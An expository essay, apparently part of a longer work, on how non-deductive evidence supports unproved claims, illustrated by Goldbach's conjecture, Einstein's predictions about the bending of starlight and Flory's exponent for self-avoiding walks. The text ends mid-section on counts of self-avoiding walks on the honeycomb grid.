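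The probability that neither of two random numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9. Since 1,000,000 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, neither t nor 1,000,000 − t is a multiple of 3 only when t leaves remainder 2, which is true of a third of all numbers. The correction for the prime 3 is therefore 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4.

Because 5 divides 1,000,000, t is a multiple of 5 exactly when 1,000,000 − t is. The chance that neither is a multiple of 5 is therefore 4/5, instead of 16/25 if the two were independent, a correction factor of 5/4.

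The corrections for larger primes are close to 1. For 7 it is 35/36, and for 11 it is 99/100. Multiplying the corrections for all primes gives about 1.7604. Althöfer and colleagues give Hardy and Littlewood's general formula for this factor, which is 1.32032 multiplied by (p − 1)/(p − 2) for each odd prime p that divides n. The only odd prime that divides n here is 5, so the factor is 1.32032 × 4/3, or about 1.7604. The prediction is therefore 3,077 × 1.7604, or about 5,417. It differs from the true count by 15, less than 0.3%.

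Powers of ten all have the same prime factors, so the correction is the same for each of them.

| n | Predicted G(n) | True G(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 135 | 127 |
| 100,000 | 810 | 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,417 | 5,402 |
| 10,000,000 | 38,793 | 38,807 |

The errors are no larger than chance would produce. A random process that yields 5,417 pairs on average would typically differ from that average by about 70.

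The model also accounts for the rises and falls in the number of pairs. If 3 divides n, the correction for 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, so multiples of 3 should have about twice as many pairs as other numbers of similar size. The difference appears even among small numbers, since 96 has seven pairs and 98 has three.

### Why a close prediction is worth more than checked cases

Pólya wrote down patterns of reasoning that explain the difference, and Gowers justifies them with Bayes's formula, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that a conjecture A implies B, and that B turns out to be true. The new credence in A is

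P(A) / (P(A) + P(B if A is false) × P(not A))

Suppose your initial credence in A is 0.5. If B had only a 1% chance of being true if A were false, your credence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 0.99. If B had a 99% chance of being true anyway, your credence rises only to about 0.503.

Confirming that 10,000,000 is the sum of two primes adds almost no support for Goldbach's conjecture. There are 38,807 ways to write it as such a sum, so even if the conjecture fails somewhere, it would almost certainly not fail there. A beginner may give the result more weight, thinking that large primes are hard to find and that such a sum would be very unlikely if the conjecture were false.

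The prediction of 38,793 is different, because if the primes had some hidden structure that affected sums of two primes, the true count could have been 20,000 or 60,000. A count within 14 of the prediction would then be a considerable coincidence. The random model also predicts about 8,248 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2, and there are 8,169. Each such test could have contradicted the model, and none of them involves adding primes.

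The random model more or less implies Goldbach's conjecture, so it can't be more probable than the conjecture. Gowers argues that it can still make the conjecture more probable, because people don't work out their credences in advance. Someone might be 95% sure of the model and 80% sure of the conjecture before noticing that one leads to the other. They then have to raise the second figure or lower the first. Because credences in mathematics are linked in this way, evidence about twin primes can reasonably change what someone thinks about Goldbach, and a counterexample to Goldbach would reduce confidence in everything else the model supports.

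The model can also be used to estimate how likely an accidental exception is. If the expected number of pairs is m and the pairs occur independently, the chance of having none is about e^(−m). Just beyond the range that computers have checked, m is at least 1.5 × 10^15, so the chance, written as a decimal, has more than 600 trillion zeros after the point. It shrinks so fast for larger numbers that adding the chances for all of them hardly changes the total.

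This figure depends on the accuracy of the model, which mathematicians have had to adjust before. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that some very short intervals contain noticeably more or fewer primes than the simple random version predicts. Gowers acknowledges one or two subtle exceptions of this kind, but thinks people understand them well enough not to worry. Mathematicians have also proved some of the model's predictions about sums of primes. Paseau notes that Hardy and Littlewood's formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of m primes is proved when m is 3 or more, which leaves only the case of two primes unproved.

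Both the checked cases and the random model support Goldbach's conjecture. The checked cases also supported the Mertens conjecture, but a comparison with coin tosses correctly suggested that it was false.

### The dispute over small numbers

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases should add little to anyone's confidence in a statement about all whole numbers. Almost all whole numbers are far larger than any that people will ever reach, so the checked ones are, in his word, "minuscule". The size of a number often affects its properties, so the sample is biased as well as small. Inferring from checked cases to all cases is called enumerative induction, and Baker also thought that mathematicians in practice do not "give weight to enumerative induction per se".

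Baker did not conclude that belief in Goldbach's conjecture is unreasonable. He credited much of the confidence in it to the tables of G(n), which show that the bias of small numbers works in the conjecture's favour. Paseau develops this point, noting that for some conjectures the early cases are the hardest, so passing them counts for more. Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)², is another example, because the expected number of primes in that interval is about N/ln N, which grows with N. For other conjectures the early cases are of little use. An odd perfect number (one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors) would have to exceed 10^1500, so checking small odd numbers no longer tests whether one exists.

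Gowers objects to Baker on different grounds. He argues that the smallness of the cases checked matters only when there is some reason to think small cases are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. If he learned that some simple quantity associated with networks of n points had a maximum of n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might find this very convincing, because anything more complicated would probably have shown up by then. In number theory he would want to check much further.

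Paseau also argues directly against the sceptic about size. Suppose we measure the strength of the evidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and each new checked case raises it at least slightly. Because the strength keeps rising but can't pass 1, it must level off, so there is some number N such that all the cases beyond N, however many anyone checks, add less than a thousandth. Nearly all the support that checked cases could ever give therefore comes from an initial stretch of small ones. A sceptic who complains that we have checked only small numbers seems to be asking for larger cases that would make hardly any difference.

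The argument is sound, but it doesn't determine N. N might be 1,000 for Goldbach and far beyond 10^316 for another conjecture. Baker could accept the argument and reply that we have no idea whether we have reached the important stretch. Paseau concludes that the argument affects only some versions of scepticism about size. His better reply is that checked cases are rarely the only evidence for a conjecture, and for Goldbach they certainly aren't.

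### Whether anything short of proof can justify belief

The philosopher James Franklin argues that the degree to which evidence supports a conjecture is a probability that does not depend on anyone's temperament, a view Paseau describes as objective Bayesian. This is a stronger claim than saying that evidence happens to persuade mathematicians. On Franklin's view, two people with the same evidence about Goldbach's conjecture ought to arrive at roughly the same credence, and either of them can be mistaken about it.

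Paseau does not commit himself to this, but he agrees that non-deductive evidence can justify belief, and he lists several further kinds for Goldbach's conjecture. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, and in 2013 Harald Helfgott extended this to every odd number from 7 upwards. Mathematicians have also proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors, and that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Each of these theorems is a consequence of Goldbach's conjecture or a slight weakening of it, and each could have turned out false.

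By Pólya's rule, how much these theorems support the conjecture depends on how likely they would be if the conjecture were false. All of them could still be true if the only exception were a single number with a hundred digits, so they are better evidence against widespread failure than against one exception. Paseau points out that the opinions of other experts also count as evidence, but opinions that all rely on the same tables are not independent.

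Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, rejects this approach. He holds that the right starting attitude to any statement is doubt, meaning the absence of belief rather than a belief that the statement is false. In his view, only a proof, a reliable intuition or a combination of the two can move someone from doubt to belief, and evidence from checked cases is never enough, however strong.

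Levy extends this doubt even to what he calls Liminal Goldbach, the claim that the conjecture holds for the smallest even number nobody has checked, which in January 2022 was 4.01 × 10^18 + 4. He admits that this claim is especially tempting to believe, but says we should doubt it because it might be false for all we know.

Levy's reason comes from outside number theory, from the question of whether the axioms of mathematics are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. People often argue that a theory must be consistent because many clever people have used it for years without finding a contradiction. Levy regards this as the same kind of inference as believing Goldbach's conjecture because many even numbers have been checked, and not good enough. He mentions the logician Joel David Hamkins's remark that before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, many clever people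 had tried and failed to refute its negation, although the negation was inconsistent with the axioms all along.

This is a fair warning about arguments from failure to find something, but the evidence for Liminal Goldbach is a formula that predicts more than a quadrillion pairs of primes. The formula has been right to within a fraction of one per cent wherever anyone has tested it on fairly large numbers. A computer could also settle the matter almost at once by finding one pair. If doubt is still the correct attitude to Liminal Goldbach, then "doubt" covers both a coin toss and a claim that any sensible person would consider almost certain.

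Levy can reply that his rule concerns outright belief, not degrees of confidence, because he treats an intuition as something to accept or doubt as a whole. Part of the disagreement is then about words, since someone can have a credence of 0.9999 in Goldbach's conjecture and still decline to assert it. The rest is about foundations. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Paseau concludes that belief in its consistency must rest partly on non-deductive evidence. Levy would rest it on intuition instead, so its justification depends on which intuitions are reliable. He also sets aside the fact that trusting a proof because a colleague or a computer has checked it relies on induction too. Anyone who accepts that induction but rejects the induction about primes would need a reason for the difference.

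Paseau goes further in the other direction and argues that someone could *know* a mathematical statement without a proof. He considers the leading philosophical accounts of knowledge, such as justified true belief, or true belief from a reliable process. Some allow non-deductive knowledge of mathematics, and the others don't apply to mathematics. He thinks that if proof were necessary, at least one account would allow knowledge by proof and exclude every other route, but none does.

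Paseau anticipates a comparison with lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket in a million has excellent evidence that it will lose, yet most philosophers deny that they know it. Paseau answers that the ticket holder would have the same evidence if the ticket were the winner, whereas evidence about numbers would differ if the facts did. That is true of the growth of G(n) in general, but much less true of a lone exception beyond the reach of computers. If 10^100 were the only exception, every table made so far would look the same. The case for knowledge is therefore weakest where the conjecture could still fail. Most philosophers also designed their accounts of knowledge for perception and memory, so their silence about proof is not strong evidence that proof is unnecessary.

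### How a fixed truth can have a probability

Gowers considers how it can make sense to call Goldbach's conjecture 99% likely when it is already either true or false. He starts with a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. The result is fixed, but a person who can't see it can reasonably say that the chance of heads is a half.

He then gives a mathematical example. He took five digits from the middle of 2^1200 and added the resulting number to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before checking he gave this one a 7% chance of being prime. The digits were 06441, and 1,006,441 turned out to be prime. The number was not random, but the 7% made sense because he had picked it by one of many arbitrary recipes, about 7% of which would give a prime. Had he used the last five digits, the number would have been even, and the right probability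 would have been 0.

We can assign a fixed statement a probability based on a class of similar statements, but it is harder to see which class Goldbach's conjecture belongs to. Gowers answers that the probability is really about whether there is a reason for the conjecture to fail, rather than about the conjecture itself. His no-coincidence principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The no-miracle principle extends this to surprising facts that have no natural description in terms of chance.

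The argument for Goldbach's conjecture has two steps. First, if some large even number n were an exception, n − p would have to be composite for every prime p below n. For 1,000,000, all 41,538 primes up to 500,000 would need composite partners, but 5,402 of them have prime ones. A larger exception would require even more primes to have composite partners, so there would have to be a reason for the pattern. The second step is to ask how often such reasons exist. Centuries of work on the primes have turned up no hint of one, and a reason strong enough to reduce G(n), the number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes, to zero somewhere should have disturbed the counts elsewhere. The probability is therefore a statement about a class of imaginable patterns, very few of which are real.

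Such a judgement depends on what a person knows, and it can be reasonable but wrong. Someone who has never seen (1 + √2)^10 has no reason to expect it to be close to a whole number, but it is about 6,725.99985. Adding (1 − √2)^10, which is tiny, gives a whole number because the square roots cancel. A person who knows this trick would class the number differently and expect it to be close to a whole number.

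In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, Simon DeDeo (2024) questions the assumption that mathematical truths have good reasons. Results in computational complexity, the study of how much work problems take, suggest that a great many theorems have only exponentially long proofs. Nobody could take in such a proof, so it can't serve as a reason. Either mathematicians somehow encounter only truths that have good reasons, or some good reasons don't turn into comparably good proofs. DeDeo finds both possibilities puzzling. If the first is true, it is unclear how people come to care about the right statements before they have any idea how to prove them.

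A stray exception to Goldbach would be a truth of this kind. Its proof could be just an immense list of failed pairs, with no explanation of why they all fail. Gowers's principle rules this out by appeal to experience, but he finds the principle "rather mysterious" and admits he has no justification for it. Belief in Goldbach also rests on the random model, which already gives an accidental exception a negligible probability, so the principle is needed only to rule out an exception with a cause.

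DeDeo's dilemma applies more naturally to the truth of the conjecture than to its failure. Gowers credits Don Zagier with the idea that many number theory problems are hard because they ask for a proof that something happens exactly as expected. If Goldbach's conjecture is true merely because nothing interferes with it, there may be no more specific reason to find. In that case, the lack of a proof after nearly three centuries is poor evidence against the conjecture.

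### Goodman's riddle and natural statements

Checked cases can support only some kinds of conjecture. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green up to some future date and blue afterwards. Every observation of a green emerald so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue.

Gowers gives a mathematical version. Suppose someone conjectures that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes, but that all other even numbers above 2 are. The smallest number on which this differs from Goldbach's conjecture has more than 300 million digits, so every case ever checked fits both equally well. Gowers uses the no-miracle principle to explain why people believe only Goldbach's conjecture. It could be false only if something astonishing happened, whereas the rival is false if the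 primes merely behave as usual, because 2^1,000,000,000 would then be the sum of two primes in a vast number of ways. The checked cases show no sign of anything astonishing, which is evidence for Goldbach's conjecture and against the rival.

Gowers adds that the rival is unnatural because it contains an arbitrary constant. He thinks that the fewer such constants a statement needs, the more natural it is and the more its confirmed cases should persuade us. What seems natural can change with knowledge. When lines join points on a circle, the number of regions starts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so doubling is the natural guess. But a short argument shows that n points can never make more than n^4 regions, a limit that doubling eventually exceeds. The simplest formula that fits both the counts and this limit is a fourth-degree polynomial in n, which gives 31 regions for six points.

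He uses this case to show how the updating works in numbers. Suppose that, before drawing the sixth point, he thinks it 75% likely that some such polynomial is exactly right. If it is wrong, he guesses that 31 might still come up by luck one time in six. Finding 31 regions then raises his credence to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 1/6) = 18/19

or about 95%. Finding 57 with seven points takes it to something like 99.5%. The starting figures are guesses based on experience with similar problems, and someone who began with others would get different answers. After a few such successes, though, the starting figure matters much less.

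### Why it is not a theorem

Even if this evidence justifies near-certainty, mathematicians don't count Goldbach's conjecture as a theorem, partly because they use theorems as premises in other arguments, whose conclusions become premises in turn. If a long argument used a hundred independent statements that were each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%. When every statement is proved, a longer argument adds only the risk of mistakes, which others can look for.

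A reader can check each step of a proof, but has to judge whether to trust the random model behind the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. The model is not a precise statement, as Gowers says of the claim that the primes are "random-like", and mathematicians learned from experience which corrections it needs. Nobody can deduce a theorem from it while its exact content is still open to revision.

Goldbach's conjecture covers every even number, but the reasons to believe it all concern typical ones. Mathematicians have known for decades that almost every even number satisfies it, and Li and Liu's result establishes that exceptions are extremely rare. Whether even one exception exists is still unknown, and the random model gives only a probability. Mathematicians can still use the conjecture if they state it as an assumption, so that everyone will know which results to withdraw if someone finds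 an exception.

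## Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight

Proof cannot establish a law of nature, because a physical theory can be free of contradictions and still describe the world wrongly, so physicists have to measure. Albert Einstein was sure that the Sun bends starlight years before anyone measured the effect. He was also sure of the amount of bending, and later became sure of a different amount.

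### The first prediction

Einstein started from the principle of equivalence, which he proposed in 1907. People in a closed box cannot tell whether it is standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space, because objects fall to the floor the same way in both cases. Suppose a ray of light enters an accelerating box through a hole in one side. The box picks up speed while the light crosses it, so the ray hits the far wall slightly lower than the hole, and its path looks curved to the people inside. If gravity has the same effects as acceleration, it must bend light too.

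The paper that turned this into a number was Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*. A ray that grazes the Sun should turn through an angle of

2GM/(c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and R the Sun's radius. Einstein rounded this to four millionths of a radian, or 0.83 seconds of arc. (A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree, and a more exact figure is 0.875.) Stars close to the Sun become visible during a total eclipse, and each should appear slightly further from the Sun than its usual position. Newton's theory gives the same angle if light consists of particles. According to Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, Henry Cavendish calculated it around 1784 and Johann von Soldner in 1803.

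Einstein was cautious in 1911, asking astronomers to look for the bending of starlight even if his reasoning seemed "insufficiently substantiated or even adventurous" (translation by the Einstein Papers Project). He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann then developed a fuller theory of gravity, which historians call the *Entwurf* (draft) theory, and it predicted the same deflection. The Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich prepared to test it in the Crimea at the eclipse of 21 August 1914. In March of that year, Einstein (1914) told his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted "the correctness of the whole system", whether or not the observation succeeded, because "the logic of the thing is too evident".

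The *Entwurf* theory was wrong. In the same letter, Einstein wrongly listed among its merits that its equations hold in a rotating frame of reference. He had checked this, probably in June 1913. In *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Janssen and Renn (2021) reconstruct the calculation from a manuscript that Besso's family kept. Einstein made several mistakes, including a sign error that they attribute to wishful thinking, and wrote "is correct" beside the result he wanted. A second calculation on the next page disagreed with the first, and he seems to have moved a factor of 3 between lines to make the two match. He did not accept until September 1915 that the equations fail for rotation.

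Freundlich reached the Crimea on 25 July 1914, according to *From the Berlin "ENTWURF" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012). War broke out a week later, and the Russians interned him and kept his telescope. Clouds would have spoiled his photographs anyway. But another German party watched the same eclipse under a perfect sky in northern Norway, according to Rüdiger's *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026). An astronomer there with the right telescope could have measured about twice the deflection Einstein was then predicting.

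### Mercury and the doubled value

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly moves round too. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 seconds of arc per century, but astronomers of Einstein's day observed 45 ± 5 seconds more than that. *Testing Relativity* (Hentschel, 2005) lists attempted explanations, including a heavier Venus, an undiscovered planet and a small change to Newton's law of gravity. Each caused discrepancies elsewhere.

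On 18 November 1915 Einstein presented a formula from his new theory, general relativity. In each orbit the perihelion should advance, in radians, by

24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time Mercury takes to go round, and e measures how elongated the ellipse is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 seconds of arc. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 seconds. Einstein later said that the result gave him heart palpitations.

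Einstein had good reason to be excited, because the formula contains nothing he could adjust. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in it for other purposes. A wrong theory could easily have given the wrong value, as the *Entwurf* theory did. Its formula has 10 in place of 24, which gives only 18 seconds of arc.

Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859, but Einstein does not seem to have built his theory to fit it. Mercury did play some part in his choice, since he gave the 18 seconds as one reason for dropping the *Entwurf* theory. But he and Besso had calculated that figure in 1913, and for two years he kept quiet about it and went on with the theory. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, because a theory that explains less than half of a discrepancy may be incomplete rather than false. In November 1915 he first chose new equations, because they keep their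 form under a much wider range of coordinate changes, and then worked out Mercury's orbit from them. His method was virtually the same as in 1913, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) points out, but the equations had changed and nothing guaranteed that they would give 43 seconds.

In the same paper Einstein raised his prediction for the deflection of starlight to 1.7 seconds of arc (1.75 in later calculations). Half of this comes from the Sun's attraction, as before, and the other half from the curvature of space near the Sun. He had previously assumed that space there was flat. The terms that describe this curvature also enter the calculation of Mercury's orbit, and he told Besso in January 1916 that they were why the new figure for Mercury was so much larger than the one the two of them had calculated earlier. Mercury's orbit therefore already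 supported the part of the theory that doubled the deflection, while the earlier deflection value had never had such support.

At the beginning of 1919, the evidence for general relativity was still mixed. The theory also implies that light leaving the Sun should shift slightly towards the red end of the spectrum, and nearly all the specialists thought their measurements contradicted this. Nobody had any data on the bending of light.

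### The 1919 eclipse

Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had realised that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be exceptionally useful because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a cluster of bright stars. Arthur Eddington of Cambridge went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and a team from the Royal Greenwich Observatory went to Sobral in Brazil. Both expeditions photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun and compared the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. The shifts they had to measure were hundredths of a millimetre on the plates. They had to distinguish between no deflection, a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds, which the British called Newtonian, and one of 1.75 arcseconds.

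The results below come from Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*. The original report gave probable errors of 0.12 for the 4-inch telescope at Sobral and 0.30 for Príncipe, meaning that the true value is as likely to lie outside the range as inside it. The table gives the larger standard deviations that scientists use now. The last column shows the results from 1979, when astronomers remeasured the surviving Sobral plates with modern equipment. The figure for the astrograph, a telescope designed for photographing the sky, comes from Will, and the figure for the 4-inch telescope comes from *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019).

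| Telescope | Usable plates | Deflection in seconds of arc | Measured again in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The decisive evidence came from the Sobral 4-inch plates, whose result is 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's value and more than six above the Newtonian one. The Príncipe result is closer to Einstein's value, but its margin of error is too wide to exclude the Newtonian value on its own.

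The Sobral astrograph went out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the temperature changed. If this enlarged the image slightly, it would have moved the stars outward, as gravity does. Correcting for this gives a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds. If the images were distorted but not enlarged, the deflection is 1.52 arcseconds. Dyson's team could not tell which was right and set the plates aside.

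### Whether the astronomers chose the answer they wanted

Earman and Glymour (1980) argued that the results were far from clear. In their view, the rejected plates were about as good as those from Príncipe, and Eddington, who admired the theory, had let his bias decide which plates to trust. Later writers turned this argument into a story of cheating.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour's critique had mistaken the scatter among the rejected plates, 0.48, for the uncertainty of the plates' result. Scatter measures how much the plates differ from one another, so it can't reveal a fault that shifts them all in the same direction, which was what the Greenwich team feared. The scatter of the Príncipe plates was 0.22, but Eddington put their full uncertainty at 0.45.

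Eddington did not make the decision either. Dyson directed the analysis of the Sobral plates and did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory, according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019). This does not show that the decision was right, since an unbiased team can still throw away good data. The new measurement of the rejected plates in 1979 is better evidence, because it gave a value much closer to Einstein's than to the Newtonian one.

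Eclipse measurements never became much more precise. William Campbell of the Lick Observatory had reported that his plates from 1918 ruled out Einstein's value, but his team's plates from 1922 gave 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds. Freundlich finally photographed an eclipse in 1929, got 2.24 ± 0.10 and declared the theory incompatible with his data. Hans Ludendorff, who directed the observatory at Potsdam, got 1.90 from the same plates. As late as 1973, an expedition to Mauritania had a margin of error of 11%.

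Radio telescopes settled the question because they can follow quasars, distant and very powerful radio sources, as the Sun passes close to them in the sky, without an eclipse. Will reports a 2009 measurement equivalent to a deflection of 1.7503 ± 0.0003 seconds of arc at the Sun's edge, where general relativity gives 1.7505. In 2002 physicists timed radio signals that passed near the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. The signals' delay, which like the bending of light depends on the curvature of space, matched the theory to within a few parts in 100,000.

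These measurements do for Einstein's prediction what a proof does for a conjecture, but a single result is less decisive than in mathematics. One counterexample refutes a general mathematical statement, whereas Freundlich's 2.24 disagreed with Einstein's theory because the measurement was wrong. According to Hentschel, Einstein thought that only a cluster of experiments pointing the same way could disprove a theory. One agreement cannot establish a theory either, because rival theories may fit the same result. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a theory with flat space-time that predicted the right deflection and orbits but no redshift. Physicists could rule it out only after Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the redshift of gamma rays in a tower at Harvard in 1960.

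### The remark about God

Einstein reportedly said that if the eclipse observations had contradicted his theory, he would have been sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The story comes from Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, a student in Berlin in 1919, who recalled that he showed her the telegram with the news. Hentschel calls the story apocryphal. She wrote it down in July 1957, two years after Einstein's death, and named Eddington as the sender, although the telegram came from the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9* gives the story more credence. A letter survives in which Einstein invited her to his house for the week when the telegram arrived.

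The telegram, dated 22 September 1919, put the deflection between 0.9 and 1.8 arcseconds. That is almost exactly the range from Einstein's old prediction to his new one, so it did not confirm the theory. Even so, he announced in a journal that the British had found the deflection his theory predicted. He still cared about the evidence, though. He sent his mother the "joyful news" and in December wrote to Eddington that if the redshift did not exist, "the whole theory would have to be abandoned", as the Einstein Papers Project translates it.

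His attitude hardened later. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even without the bending of light, the motion of Mercury's perihelion or the redshift. The remark about God sounds like the older Einstein, and a recollection from 1957 is weak evidence of what he thought in 1919.

### The unified field theory

From about 1920 until his death in 1955, Einstein looked for a unified field theory, a single set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism whose solutions would include particles such as the electron. He proposed one version after another and abandoned each one. The *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (2018), which covers 1925 to 1927, already refers to "yet another stillborn unified field theory".

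Einstein said that faith in the "logical simplicity" of the laws was the best guide, and that a theorist who had it could start from relatively little empirical knowledge. He believed he had found general relativity this way. But according to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), he exaggerated the role of mathematics in that discovery and played down physical ideas such as the equality of gravitational and inertial mass. At the time, he had sometimes undervalued the mathematics instead. In his March 1914 letter to Besso, he called the general theory of invariants, which he would need the following year, "only an impediment".

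*Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) traces the failure of Einstein's unified theories to his reliance on mathematical beauty. That can't be the whole explanation because, as the essay acknowledges, the standard model of particle physics also rests on a few simple ideas about symmetry. A bigger difference is that his unified theories had little input from experiment, as *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (2020) points out. He had no known discrepancy like Mercury's 43 seconds to explain, so he lacked the clear feedback that expert intuition depends on.

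Einstein felt sure of the *Entwurf* theory, general relativity and the unified theory largely because the ideas in each seemed to him to fit together. An incoherent theory is probably wrong, so this feeling was some evidence that a theory was right. But the feeling was as strong in 1914, when he expected half the true deflection, as in 1919.

Einstein tested his unified theories in one way, by checking whether their equations had solutions that behave like electrons, and he dropped the versions that failed. Each failure counted against only one set of equations, so it could not refute his belief that the right set existed.

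## Self-avoiding walks and the dispute over unproved results

Einstein's first value for the bending of starlight came from a careful argument but was half the true one. In the 1940s, by contrast, the chemist Paul Flory used an argument that physicists now consider unsound to estimate how far a long chain molecule spreads out. For a molecule confined to a flat surface, the argument gives a value that nearly everyone still believes to be exact, although nobody has proved it. In 1993 and 1994 mathematicians and physicists argued in print about how to treat such results.

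### How far a self-avoiding walk gets

A self-avoiding walk is a path on a grid that never visits the same point twice. In *SAWs, trails, kites, patterns*, Grimmett (2026) traces the idea to the theory of polymers, long chain molecules whose links cannot occupy the same place. On the square grid there are 4 walks of one step, 12 of two steps and 36 of three. Each three-step walk can continue in three ways without turning straight back, which makes 108, but 8 of these would close a square, leaving 100 walks of four steps.

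R measures how far walks of N steps spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance between start and end, with all walks equally likely. Of the 12 two-step self-avoiding walks, 4 go straight and end 2 units away, while 8 turn a corner and end √2 away. The average squared distance is 32/12, or about 2.67. For an ordinary random walk, which may step back, it is exactly 2. After ten steps, the average is about 26.2 for self-avoiding walks and 10 for ordinary ones.

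An ordinary walk has R = √N, so 10,000 steps take it about 100 units from its start. Physicists expect R for a self-avoiding walk to grow like N^ν, where the exponent ν depends on the dimension of the grid. If ν is 3/4, a self-avoiding walk of 10,000 steps ends about 1,000 units from its start, up to a constant factor.

### Flory's argument

Flory balanced two costs. The first is stretching. Very few ordinary walks of N steps end much further than √N from their start, and the fraction that reach a distance R falls off roughly like e^(−R²/N). The second is crowding. If N points lie scattered through a region of width R in d dimensions, the density is about N/R^d, so each of the N points has about N/R^d others next to it. That makes about N²/R^d near-collisions in all. Without the constants, the total cost is

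R²/N + N²/R^d

A tightly coiled walk has a high crowding cost and a stretched one has a high stretching cost. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to R is zero:

2R/N = dN²/R^(d+1), so R^(d+2) = (d/2)N³

R is therefore proportional to N^(3/(d+2)). In two dimensions with N = 10,000, the sum of the stretching and crowding terms is smallest at R = 1,000, where each term is 100. At R = 500 or R = 2,000, the sum is 425.

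| Dimension | Flory's exponent | Accepted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | about 0.5876 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The exponent in one dimension is 1, because a self-avoiding walk on a line must go straight. In four dimensions physicists expect a small logarithmic correction to √N. The three-dimensional exponent comes from computer simulations, and *Self-avoiding trails in two and three dimensions* (2026) gives it as 0.58759700 ± 0.00000040. Flory's 0.6 is therefore about 2% too high. For a walk of a million steps, N^0.6 is 19% larger than N^0.5876.

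The argument's reasoning is much worse than its answers. Taken literally, it implies that almost all walks of 10,000 steps end about 1,000 units from where they start. At a distance of R = 1,500, the quantity the argument minimizes is 69 higher than at the minimum, which would make such walks rarer by a factor of about e^69. In simulations, the distances vary by a large fraction of their average, however long the walk is.

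Physicists usually explain Flory's success as a cancellation of errors, as Pierre-Gilles de Gennes did in his 1979 book on polymers. Flory overestimated the crowding, because the points of a self-avoiding walk keep apart and are not scattered at random. He also overestimated the resistance to stretching, because he took it from ordinary walks, and a self-avoiding walk spreads out anyway. The exponent depends on the balance between crowding and resistance to stretching, so the errors partly offset each other.

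If this is right, correcting only one of the errors should make the prediction worse. *Flory Exponents from a Self-Consistent Renormalization Group* reports that controlled approximations meant to improve on Flory are indeed "not nearly as good". It also offers a derivation of his formula by a standard method of physics, which it suggests may explain why the formula works so well. But the derivation gives 3/5 in three dimensions too, so it can't be entirely right.

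Another way to test Flory's reasoning is to change the problem slightly. *Random Walks with Long-Range Self-Repulsion on Proper Time* describes simulations of chains in which the repulsion between two points depends on the number of steps between them. An argument like Flory's gave a good approximation only for the ordinary chain, and the researchers wrote that the "deep reason for such an agreement escapes us".

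Physicists have proposed many formulas in Flory's style for self-avoiding walks on a grid with points removed at random. According to *Statistics of self-avoiding walks on randomly diluted lattice*, their predictions range from about 0.71 to 0.78 in two dimensions, and all of them are reasonable numerically. A method that gives plausible answers from several incompatible assumptions provides little evidence for any of those assumptions. Flory's argument alone was therefore not a good reason to believe in 3/4, although that value is probably right.

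### Nienhuis's number

Cutting a self-avoiding walk of m + n steps after step m gives two shorter self-avoiding walks, so there are at most as many walks of m + n steps as pairs of walks with m and n steps. The number of n-step walks therefore grows roughly like μ^n, where μ is a fixed number called the connective constant. Grimmett gives μ as approximately 2.64 for the square grid, but nobody has an exact formula for it.

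On the honeycomb grid, whose cells are hexagons, three edges meet at each point. The numbers of walks with one to ten steps are

3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 90, 174, 336, 648, 1,218

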